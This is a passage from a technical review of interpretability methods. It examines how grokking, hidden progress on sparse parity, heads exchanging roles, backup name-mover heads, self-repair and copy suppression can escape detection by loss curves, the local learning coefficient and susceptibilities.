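The same steering test also revealed an asymmetry that often did not show up in the susceptibilities. In another set of runs, the cheese was fixed in the top-left corner for half of the training episodes. Agents from nearly all of these runs were harder to steer when the mouse started directly to the right of the cheese or directly below it. Those directions stood out in the susceptibilities in 41 runs but not in 63. In those 63, the asymmetry was still 0.17, compared with 0.25 in the 41. Elliott and colleagues do not know what sustains it.

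## Mechanisms that form or change while the loss stays flat

A single network's internal structure can also change during training while its loss hardly moves. The loss is exactly constant along the curve ab = 1, but this is rare. More often, it changes too little to stand out from the noise or changes only on inputs that nobody is evaluating, so it matters which loss stayed flat and on which data.

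### Grokking on modular addition

The best-understood example is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, does badly on held-out data for a long time, and then abruptly generalises. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer that groks addition modulo 113. Given a and b, it must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 hidden units in its MLP block. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, and it generalised after roughly 10,000. Training included strong weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights towards zero.

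The finished network treats addition as rotation. For a frequency k, let ω_k = 2πk/113. The first layer of weights turns a into cos(ω_k a) and sin(ω_k a), a point on a circle, and does the same for b. The attention heads and the MLP block then combine these using the identity

cos(ω_k(a + b)) = cos(ω_k a) · cos(ω_k b) − sin(ω_k a) · sin(ω_k b)

and its counterpart for the sine. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(ω_k(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is right. A single frequency also gives some wrong answers a value very close to 1. The network therefore adds up five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves reinforce one another at the right answer and interfere elsewhere.

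A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss markedly, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent.

Nanda and colleagues used these ablations to define two measures computable at any checkpoint. For the restricted loss, they kept only the constant term and the key frequencies in the logits. For the excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training data. A memorising network's logits are spread over many frequencies, so removing five raises its loss only slightly. They used the two measures to divide training into three phases.

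| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |

The training loss falls during memorisation, then stays flat through the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that on some training pair every wrong answer has a logit of 0 and the right answer has a logit of 12, all from memorisation. The loss is log(1 + 112 · e^−12), or about 0.0007. Later, memorisation and the Fourier circuit each supply 6 of the 12. The loss is unchanged, but the excluded loss has risen from 0.0007 to 0.245, and the restricted loss has fallen from 4.73, the value for a blind guess among 113 answers, to 0.245.

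The held-out loss needs a different explanation, because memorisation does not help on new pairs. The restricted loss began to fall before the held-out loss, so the rest of the network was probably still producing confident wrong answers that outweighed the circuit's output.

Loss curves alone would give the wrong dates for the circuit's formation. The loss on training pairs falls once, in the first 1,400 epochs, and does not visibly change when the circuit forms later. The loss on held-out pairs falls during cleanup, thousands of epochs after the circuit began to form, so an S-curve fitted to it would place the learning time during cleanup. However, the published curves are averages over pairs, so the losses on individual held-out pairs could have changed earlier in directions that cancelled.

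Weight decay seems to drive the change. Without it or some other form of regularisation, the network did not grok. Varma and colleagues' explanation, as described by Barez and colleagues, is that a memorising circuit competes with a generalising circuit that is more efficient under weight decay. Experiments confirmed two new effects that this explanation predicted. In "ungrokking", a network that generalises loses that ability after further training on too little data. In "semi-grokking", delayed generalisation is only partial. Grokking also occurs outside algorithmic tasks, and researchers can induce or eliminate it by controlling the size of the initial weights.

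When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough training pairs, the gap disappeared, and the training and held-out losses fell sharply together. Language models see much of their text only once or a few times, so this way of hiding a circuit may be less common in them.

### Slow growth in sparse parity

A circuit can also grow without showing in the loss when there is nothing to memorise. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on sparse parity, using fresh random examples at every step. Each input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them, whose positions are not given to the network. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. If the label is x₁x₂x₃, the product x₁x₂x₄ agrees with it exactly half the time, so a guess with two of the three bits correct does no better than chance.

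The error stays near chance for a long stretch and then drops sharply. Several observations count against explaining this as a random search that eventually succeeds. On small problems, training time grew roughly as a power of n, with the exponent set by k, whereas a naive search over weights would take time exponential in n. In a million trials, no run finished far ahead of the typical time, although a random search is most likely to succeed at the very start. Runs that shared initial weights but saw different data finished at similar times. Widening the network stopped helping beyond some point, though in a random search it should work like running more searches in parallel.

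Barak and colleagues explain the steady progress through the gradient. Take 31 bits, the label y = x₁x₂, and a single ReLU unit whose weights all equal 1. With the loss −y · ŷ, where ŷ is the unit's output, the gradient for weight i is

g_i = −E[ x₁x₂ · x_i · 1(Σx > 0) ],

where the last factor is 1 if the bits sum to more than zero and 0 otherwise. For i = 1, the two copies of x₁ multiply to 1 and leave x₂, which tends to be positive when the sum is positive. This gives g₁ ≈ −0.072. For i = 3, the product x₁x₂x₃ remains, and its relation to the sum is much weaker, so g₃ ≈ 0.0025. The gradients on the two relevant weights are therefore 29 times as large as those on the other 29 weights, from the first step. One unit cannot compute the parity, so this has little effect on accuracy until a network combines several such units. The team proves that two-layer networks reach a solution this way,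 but only for particular initial weights and for batch sizes that grow like n^k. Their experiments also succeeded with batches of a single example.

Barak and colleagues can follow the whole course of training for an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own block of bits, with one relevant bit per block. Suppose k = 3, each block has 100 bits, and all weights start at 1. Under continuous gradient descent, the irrelevant weights stay at 1, and each relevant weight w obeys dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t). At t = 0.5 the relevant weights have doubled, but the error is still 49.8 per cent. At t = 0.9 they have reached 10, and the error is about 34 per cent. At t = 0.99 they have reached 100, more than the combined weight of the other 99 bits in each block, and the error is zero. Barak and colleagues prove that as the blocks grow, the share of training time such a network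 spends with an error of at least 49 per cent approaches one.

The loss looks flat here partly because small changes are hard to see. In the same example, the loss is −w³, which falls from −1 to −8 by the halfway point, a drop too small to notice next to the −1,000,000 it reaches at t = 0.99. Whenever the gradient of the loss drives the growth of a mechanism, that growth lowers the average loss, and an evaluation on enough data could in principle detect it. In grokking, however, weight decay can push the network from one solution to another without lowering the training loss, so measuring that loss more precisely would not reveal the change.

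Susceptibilities would probably also work poorly on the parity plateau, since the network's output is still almost unrelated to the label and the covariances they rely on would be weak. The LLC is hard to interpret there because its definition assumes a minimum of the loss, and a network on the plateau is not near the solution it will reach.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a milder case in a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later make up its induction circuit began to compose, meaning that the later heads' weights came to read from the directions that the earlier heads write to. The average loss was falling in this period because the model was learning common short phrases, so neither the loss nor the LLC gave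 a separate sign of the circuit. The attention patterns of induction heads appeared only after step 8,500. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit were in place before any measurable change in outputs or attention.

### What the LLC registers during grokking

Two solutions with the same training loss can have different LLCs. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) base their account of grokking on this difference in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. In their view, the memorising and generalising solutions occupy separate basins, regions of weight space where the training loss is close to zero. The generalising basin has the lower LLC, and training eventually moves the network into it.

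Cullen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with squared activations and 1,024 hidden units to add modulo 53, using 100 random seeds, and estimated the LLC from the training data alone. Training accuracy saturated almost immediately. While it stayed essentially flat, the LLC climbed to a peak, then fell as validation accuracy rose sharply. The LLC kept falling after both accuracies had levelled off. During that last stretch, the trace of the Hessian, which sums the curvature in every direction, reversed and began to rise. They suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network's representation at this point without changing its answers.

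So the LLC does detect a change that the training loss doesn't show, and it needs no held-out data. It is less clear which part of the change it detects, because the comparison covers losses, accuracies and curvature but nothing like the excluded loss. Without such a measure, we can't tell whether the LLC peaked when the generalising features began to form or only when memorisation began to decline.

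Cullen and colleagues' evidence that the generalising basin is the simpler one comes from their measured curves, because their formulas do not establish it. For addition modulo p with K hidden units, the formulas give an LLC between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2 for the memorising solution and K(3p − 1)/2 for the generalising solution. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorising LLC is at most 27,136 and the generalising LLC is 80,896, whereas the theory predicts that the generalising LLC is lower. The two figures are not comparable, because the memorising formula treats the hidden weights as frozen and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also present the generalising figure as a generic reference value, which would be lower if the network effectively used fewer distinct hidden units.

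Susceptibilities might shrink during grokking, since they vanish for a component that matters equally to every answer. A memorising network can rely on different weights for different training pairs, whereas the Fourier circuit handles all pairs in much the same way. As the circuit takes over, the differences between pairs could shrink, and the components that now perform the whole computation could have susceptibilities close to zero. This follows from the formula if the circuit is uniform enough, and it would be easy to test on a network this small.

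### Heads that exchange roles

A mechanism can also persist while its parts change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model has 154 public checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training. In the task they analysed most closely, the model reads a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". In another, it has to complete a range of years with an end year later than the start year.

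At each checkpoint they estimated how much each connection between components mattered to the task, then searched for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. They also scored the attention heads in each circuit for known behaviours. A name-mover head attends to the correct name and copies it to the output. A successor head responds to an item such as "Thursday" by making "Friday" more likely.

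In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, in layer 5, lost its successor behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. Performance on the tasks stayed steady. Circuit membership kept changing at other checkpoints too, more so in the two smallest models, and the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed substantially even late in training.

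The algorithm for the John and Mary task persisted through these changes. Induction heads, joined in the larger models by heads that detect duplicate tokens, signal which name has already occurred twice. A second group of heads uses this signal to direct the name movers away from the repeated name, and the name movers then copy the other one, with help from heads that suppress repeated words. For each step of the algorithm, Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of ablating the relevant heads by the effect of ablating every head that could have influenced the same target. The ratios were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that produce the answer. They did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles.

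The gap between the logits of two names, averaged over 70 prompts, stayed steady, but this doesn't show that the loss stayed flat. The model was learning other things over the same period, and a head that stopped copying names may have started doing something that lowers the loss elsewhere. The behaviour scores can also mislead, because a head may score lower as a successor head while having more influence on the output. Tigges and colleagues suspect that self-repair, in which other components compensate for a lost one, helps keep performance stable, but they leave the cause open. Even so, per-token loss on the names would at best stay level while one head took over copying from another, and it could not show which head was doing the copying.

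The LLC of the whole model is not much better at detecting such changes. Swapping two heads within a layer is a permutation symmetry, so it leaves the LLC unchanged. An exchange between layers, as with the successor heads, is not a symmetry, so the LLC might change slightly, but nothing would link that change to those heads. A refined LLC for each head is more likely to detect the exchange.

When two heads swap roles, their susceptibilities should swap too, but analyses based only on distances between tokens would miss the exchange. Suppose two tokens have susceptibilities (−2, 0) and (0, 1) to a pair of heads. After the swap, the vectors become (0, −2) and (1, 0). Each head's values have changed, but the distance between the tokens is still √5. Clustering and UMAP plots depend on these distances, so they would look the same after a clean exchange. Detecting it would require tracking individual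 heads across checkpoints. At Baker and colleagues' $2,000 per checkpoint for a mid-sized Pythia model, covering all 154 would cost about $300,000.

### Solutions that training simplifies or replaces

The theory behind the LLC offers a reason for training to abandon a solution that already works. In Bayesian statistics, the share of the posterior that a region of weight space receives depends on its free energy. For a region around a solution with loss L and LLC λ, after n samples, this is approximately

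F ≈ n · L + λ · log n.

The region with the lower free energy has the larger share. The first term of the free energy penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises complexity. The first term grows much faster with n. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.21 and an LLC of 60, while solution B has a loss of 0.20 and an LLC of 100.

| Samples n | A's penalty for its higher loss (0.01 · n) | B's penalty for its complexity (40 · log n) | Lower free energy |
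|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | A |
| 42,600 | 426 | 426 | about equal |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | B |

If the losses differed by only 0.001, the switch would not happen until about 527,000 samples. A simple solution can therefore persist for a long time when a more complex one is barely more accurate, and the loss hardly changes when the switch finally happens.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used this tradeoff to explain why a solution appears during training and then disappears. Their transformers read up to 16 examples of a linear relationship, in which a hidden task vector determines how eight input numbers combine into one noisy output. The transformers predict each output from the examples before it. In training, the hidden vectors come from a fixed set of M. One good strategy is ridge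 regression, which estimates the vector from the examples alone and works for any vector. The other, dMMSE, averages the M training vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. It is more accurate than ridge regression on the training tasks but less accurate on new ones. As M grows, the gap in training loss between the two strategies shrinks.

The team trained networks with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768 and one run with an unlimited supply of tasks. Networks with M up to 128 ended close to dMMSE, those with M of 362 or more ended close to ridge, and those with M of 182 or 256 ended between the two. Networks with M from 16 to 128 first learned a general method and then lost it, so their loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression before rising again. The rise began at about step 2,600 for M = 16 and step 14,700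 for M = 128.

The switch improves the average training loss only slightly, so it is hard to detect there. Per-token loss shows it more clearly, because the two strategies' predictions differ most when the network has seen few examples. Carroll and colleagues found that the third, fourth and fifth predictions contributed most to the difference they measured between the two. But a further fall in the loss on those predictions looks like ordinary progress, and only the loss on new tasks shows that the network has become worse at generalizing.

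For the smaller of the intermediate values of M, the LLC spiked at about the turning point, as expected if a more complex solution was taking over. For the larger ones, the spike was faint or missing. Carroll and colleagues point out that in those runs the switch happened close to a general decline in the LLC, which affected every network and may have hidden it. This is a weakness of using one number for the whole model, because a mechanism that adds complexity can go unnoticed while another part of the network becomes simpler.

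According to the formula, networks should eventually reach the more accurate solution, dMMSE, for every M, but those with M of 362 or more never left ridge regression. They may have lacked the capacity for dMMSE or needed more training, or gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian rule. The team reaches no firm conclusion.

Hoogland and colleagues had already observed the general decline in the LLC in their regression experiments. Their network had about 50,000 parameters and trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. Its LLC rose until about step 40,000 and then fell until step 320,000. During the fall, performance on typical sequences kept improving. Many of the weights in the final layer normalisation, which rescales activations before the output, went to zero, so the network's predictions came to depend on only a few dimensions. At the same time, the network became worse at sequences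 with unusually large inputs. Per-token loss would show this if the evaluation data contained enough such sequences, but they are rare in the training distribution.

Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse of these weights explains part of the fall in the LLC, because it makes the output insensitive to many other weights. The estimate may exaggerate how free those other weights have become because, as in the toy network, the sampler's spring makes a direction with low curvature contribute less than its true ½. The estimate can therefore fall because the loss has become less sensitive to some weights, even if the network still uses them. Susceptibilities would similarly shrink towards zero for every token when perturbing a component hardly changes the loss, because the component's observable would hardly vary.

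The free energy formula explains simplifications less well than it explains the switch to dMMSE. If two solutions have the same loss, the formula favours the simpler one from the start, so it predicts the direction of the change but doesn't explain the delay. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of the stages with falling LLC an open problem. Carroll and colleagues say that their tradeoff does not cover grokking either, though terms left out of the approximation might. Cullen and colleagues add that the dataset is fixed in grokking, so n does not grow with training time. They use the theory only to rank the basins, and leave the timing to be explained by optimisation dynamics.

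### Would a better-chosen loss reveal the change?

A defender of loss-based methods could answer that researchers were measuring the wrong loss. Excluded loss and restricted loss change steadily while the ordinary loss curves are flat. The loss on new tasks shows the switch away from ridge regression, and the loss on outlying inputs shows the harm done by the collapsed weights.

Someone has to choose the loss, and Nanda and colleagues could define theirs only after reverse-engineering the finished network by hand. They describe their measures as specific to small networks on one task, and say that larger models will need task-independent ones. Barez and colleagues note more generally that researchers typically derive progress measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

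The hard part was discovering that the network works with frequencies. There are only 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, so it is then easy to remove them one at a time and see which matter. Nanda and colleagues tracked how strongly the weights concentrated on a few frequencies, which requires knowing that the network uses frequencies but not which ones. This measure was less sensitive and rose sharply only during cleanup, when the held-out loss was already falling.

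Other cases require less prior knowledge. A researcher who only suspects that a network might specialise can measure its loss on new tasks. Carroll and colleagues ran a second analysis that did not require even that suspicion. They applied principal component analysis to the predictions of all their networks throughout training, and the second component matched the difference between ridge regression and dMMSE, although they had supplied neither as an input. However, they had a family of training runs on a single known problem to compare.

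Some signals require no knowledge of the mechanism. In the grokking network, the sum of the squared weights fell smoothly while the circuit formed. In the parity networks, the largest change in any weight since initialisation grew throughout the plateau and distinguished real learning from training on random labels. Hoogland and colleagues argue that the LLC can also reveal developments that the loss does not, without prior understanding of the mechanism. Their regression experiment partly supports this. The LLC marked four boundaries between stages, and only two of them were also clearly visible in the loss.

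A signal of this kind shows that something is changing, but not what. Hoogland and colleagues accept this, and they expect only large-scale changes to stand out in the LLC. They found no significant change in structure or behaviour in the last stage of either of their models. When they trained the language model with five seeds, the LLC divided that last stage further in three of them, but they draw no conclusion from this because the estimates are too noisy late in training.

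## Redundant and cancelling circuits

A component can affect a network's output and still look unimportant when researchers perturb it, because other components compensate. Three arrangements can produce this result. In additive sharing, several components each supply part of an effect. In a backup arrangement, one component acts only to the extent that another fails. In cancellation, components push the same prediction in opposite directions, and only the remainder reaches the output. The per-token loss contains no information about how much each component contributes to the output. Ablations and susceptibilities provide some, but researchers usually apply them to one component at a time, and a component's effect on its own can differ greatly from its effect together with others.

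### Backup and sharing with two weights

Consider a network with two weights, u and v, whose output is

f = u + max(0, 1 − u) · v.

The target is 1, the loss is ½(f − 1)², and the output is f = u + v(1 − u), where u is the primary weight and v is a backup that supplies a share of any shortfall. With u = 0.8 and v = 1, the primary supplies 0.8, the backup supplies the missing 0.2, and the loss is zero. Removing u leaves the loss at zero because the backup then supplies the whole output. Removing v reduces the output to 0.8 and raises the loss to 0.02. Removing both raises the loss to 0.5, 25 times the sum of the two separate effects.

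While u is below 1, the loss equals ½(1 − u)²(1 − v)², which is zero at v = 1 whatever the value of u. The observable for u is then zero wherever the sampler goes, so its covariance with every token's loss is zero and u has no susceptibility. The value of u would have to rise by 0.2 before the loss changed, which is about three and a half standard deviations at the settings Baker and colleagues used for their main model. The backup, v, has a small susceptibility because changing it by d raises the loss by 0.02d². A ranking by susceptibility would therefore put the backup above u, which supplies four fifths of the output.

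A real attention head affects many predictions, so its observable is not zero everywhere. Suppose a backup protects only one token from changes to the head. That token's loss stays constant as the head's weights vary, so it contributes nothing to the covariance. The rest of the susceptibility comes from the covariance of the head's observable with the average loss. Apart from the estimator's correction term, the protected token therefore has the same susceptibility as a token the head does not affect.

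Disturbing both weights together does not help much if the disturbances are small. With the same sampler settings, letting both u and v vary raises the expected loss by only about 8 per cent over letting v vary alone. Setting u to zero first helps far more, because it raises the curvature of the loss in v, (1 − u)², from 0.04 to 1. Susceptibilities computed on a network with one component ablated might therefore reveal backups that the same calculation on the intact network would miss.

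Additive sharing is easier to detect. Let two weights a and b each supply ½, with loss (a + b − 1)². If u and v now stand for changes in a and b, the loss is

K(u, v) = (u + v)².

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses this function to illustrate how weights can change while behaviour stays the same. Changing either weight alone affects the loss, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does not.

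| Change | Loss with a backup | Loss with additive sharing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Remove u (or a) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Remove v (or b) | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Remove both | 0.5 | 1 |
| Change u (or a) by a small d | 0 | d² |
| Change v (or b) by a small d | 0.02d² | d² |
| Raise one and lower the other by d | about 0.02d² | 0 |

As in the earlier toy network with output ab, the pair has an LLC of ½ and so does each weight on its own, so adding the single-component values counts one constraint twice. Ji and colleagues show that, for a quadratic loss, the estimate for a group is never larger than the sum of its members' estimates. They also report a group of eight redundant heads in Pythia-1B where measurements on single heads did not track the effect of ablating the heads together. Sharing thus hides how components divide the work but not the components themselves, while a backup can hide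 a component completely.

### Name movers and their backups

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the first detailed example of backup in a language model while checking for missing parts of a circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, performs the John and Mary task. They measured the difference between the logits of the two names, which averaged 3.56 in favour of the right one. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name occurred twice while keeping information about the grammar.

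To check that they had not missed any name-mover heads, the team ablated the three they had found, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head), together. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had begun to influence the output directly. The team chose the eight with the most influence and called them backup name movers.

Before the ablation, four of these eight heads behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. "Backup" therefore describes what a head does on this task after this ablation, and the head may do something different on other text.

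A circuit that leaves out its backups can still reproduce the model's behaviour. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them, either circuit alone matches its output perfectly. In the GPT-2 study, Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They remove the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compare the logit differences F that remain:

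incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

Their circuit of 26 heads did well when K was random or was one whole class of heads. But a greedy search found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. The heads in these sets came from several classes and had no obvious common function. Testing every possible set is impractical even for this circuit, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

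For several years, researchers found backups mainly by noticing that an ablation did less harm than expected. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a systematic search. Their method starts from a set S of primary components that the researcher supplies. For every other component c, it measures how much ablating c changes the model's logits, once with S in place and once with S removed, and takes the difference:

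score(c) = E(effect of c without S) − E(effect of c with S).

E is the average squared change in the logits, weighted by the probabilities the intact model gives to each token. In the toy network, E is just the squared change in output. Removing v changes the output by 0.2 when u is present and by 1 when u is gone, so v's score is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. A component whose removal has the same effect in both conditions scores zero, even if that effect is large.

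Gong and colleagues found that removing GPT-2 small's three primary name-mover heads changed the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They then ranked the 141 other heads by score. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best standard score computed on the intact model. When, as a control, they removed other sets of three heads matched for depth, damage and shift in outputs, the 94 per cent figure dropped to about 40 per cent, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

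To check that the heads they found carry out the repair, they held those heads at their original outputs after removing the name movers, which sharply reduced the logit difference. The same approach improved incomplete circuits in eight other models from six architecture families, compared with adding randomly chosen components.

Gong and colleagues also prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activations, the output's derivatives and the effect of ablating it alone. For example, setting u = 1 in the toy network multiplies the backup v by zero, so the output stays at 1 whatever v is. The proof does not cover susceptibilities, but they also fail to distinguish the two in this example, since v's observable is zero.

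This result means that when ablating a component alone has no effect, more data or a better estimator may not show whether the component is unused or a backup. Conditional co-ablation can help, but a researcher must first name the primary set, so the method completes a circuit that someone has already found. This is a limitation for methods that start without a task. Trying every set of three heads in GPT-2 small as the primary set would mean repeating the search nearly half a million times.

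### Self-repair on facts and on ordinary text

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair, or compensation for lost components, in a model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, to compare two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds directly to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

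In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 caused the attention heads of layer 20 to contribute more. Some later MLP blocks, which had been lowering the logit of the preferred answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

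In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied individual heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of the Pile, and repeated the experiment on other models. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

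Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better on that token without the head. A head's average self-repair is therefore a poor guide to the amount in any particular prediction.

Part of the repair comes from plain arithmetic. Before producing logits, a transformer adds up the outputs of its components and divides by a factor S that is proportional to the size of the sum. Removing a head that agrees with the others makes the sum smaller, so the factor falls to some S′ and everything that remains is scaled up. If no other component responds, the change in the logit is

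Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. For example, take a logit of 15, a head that contributed 0.5, and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30, the loss of the head subtracts 0.51, and the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's contribution has been made up without any backup component. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

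They conclude that some self-repair may be a by-product of the experiment. An ablation can produce combinations of activations that no real input would cause, and the network's response to them may not reflect a function it learned. This objection is weaker for the John and Mary task, because Gong and colleagues got much better recovery from the true name movers than from equally damaging sets. But a small ablation effect by itself is weak evidence of a backup.

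Susceptibilities are less exposed to this problem because they use small changes to the weights, but for the same reason they can miss a backup that responds only to a large failure. Proportional compensation also affects them. Suppose later components undo a fraction r of any change in a head's contribution, however small. The curvature of the loss with respect to the head's weights is then multiplied by (1 − r)². With r = 0.7, the curvature falls to 9 per cent of its uncompensated value. In the earlier toy network, a stiff spring makes the susceptibility proportional to the square of the curvature, so the susceptibility would fall to under 1 per cent. The 70 per cent figure comes from ablations of whole layers on factual prompts, so this calculation illustrates the mechanism rather than estimating the effect for a typical head. It does suggest that a well-compensated head could look almost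 inert.

### Heads that suppress a prediction

The GPT-2 study also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the logit of the name they attend to, which works against the correct answer on the John and Mary task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary text and found that it corrects overconfident copying.

Given the words "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The mechanism is visible in the head's weights. For 85 per cent of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most.

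McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains by removing everything else the head does. They kept only its attention to the earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' logits. They then compared the resulting shift in the model's predictions with the shift from ablating the head's direct effect completely. By this measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's behaviour.

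Cancellation of this kind produces self-repair without any spare component. In Rushing and Nanda's example, one component adds x to a logit, and a later component that depends on it subtracts 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, although the component's direct effect was x. They found individual neurons that behave like this. In Llama-7B, a single neuron restored at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect on over 40 per cent of the tokens where that head mattered most.

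On the John and Mary task, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the self-repair after name-mover ablation to the two negative heads. When the name movers copy a name, backup heads attend to it less and negative heads attend to it more. Ablating the name movers reverses both effects, so the backup heads copy the name more and the negative heads suppress it less. Both changes raise the name's logit.

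The two negative heads also back each other up. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a token, the model no longer predicts it strongly, so head 11.10 has less to suppress. If head 10.7 is removed, head 11.10 suppresses more. Two heads can be redundant with each other while opposing other heads, and the effect of ablating one of them reflects both relationships.

### What the sign of a susceptibility shows

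Defenders of susceptibilities can reply that cancellation is what the method handles best. A susceptibility has a sign, and Baker and colleagues interpret a positive value as suppression. Two heads that cancel in the output might then be detectable by their opposite signs. Their results give this some support, since the heads outside the induction circuit tend to suppress the repeated sequences that the circuit expresses.

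A small example suggests that the sign need not identify a head that lowers a token's logit. Suppose that when the word "love" has appeared earlier in a text, it is the next word 20 per cent of the time. One weight, p, raises its logit and another, n, lowers it. The logit relative to the alternative is z = p − n, and the average loss is lowest at z = −1.39, where the model gives "love" a probability of 20 per cent.

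Raising n has the same effect on z as lowering p. The sampler's spring restrains increases and decreases equally, so perturbing either weight produces the same distribution of z. Every loss in the susceptibility formula depends only on z, so the two weights have exactly the same susceptibility to "love", although one promotes the word and the other suppresses it.

Both susceptibilities to "love" have the same sign, but that sign depends on the sampler. Relative to the average loss, the loss on "love" falls linearly as z rises, so the sign depends on whether the draws with the highest average loss lie at higher or lower z. The average loss has a second derivative of 0.16 at its minimum and rises more steeply towards higher z. If the spring is weak, the draws spread further towards lower z, and both susceptibilities are negative. If the spring's stiffness γ exceeds about 0.16 · nβ, both are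 positive. This is the case at nβ = 30 and γ = 300, so both weights would count as suppressing "love".

Real heads differ in much more than the sign of their output, so a real copier and a real suppressor would probably have different susceptibilities. But the example shows that "suppression" in Baker and colleagues' sense describes which losses rise together, not which way a component pushes a logit.

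This may be partly why Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between each head's average susceptibility on a token and the average direct effect of the head's output weights on that token's logit. The correlations were very weak, and the slopes varied in sign.

However, the test was coarse, because it averaged over all of a token's contexts and all dimensions of a head's output. Copy suppression would probably disappear in such an average, since head 10.7 suppresses whichever token it attends to and has no fixed list of targets. The test also did not single out neurons that earlier work would have classified as suppressing. The result is evidence against a simple translation between the two vocabularies, but it is only weak evidence about whether susceptibilities can find a suppressor. A more direct test would measure the susceptibilities of heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small on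 text where McDougall and colleagues have shown what these heads do.

### Redundancy that forms during learning

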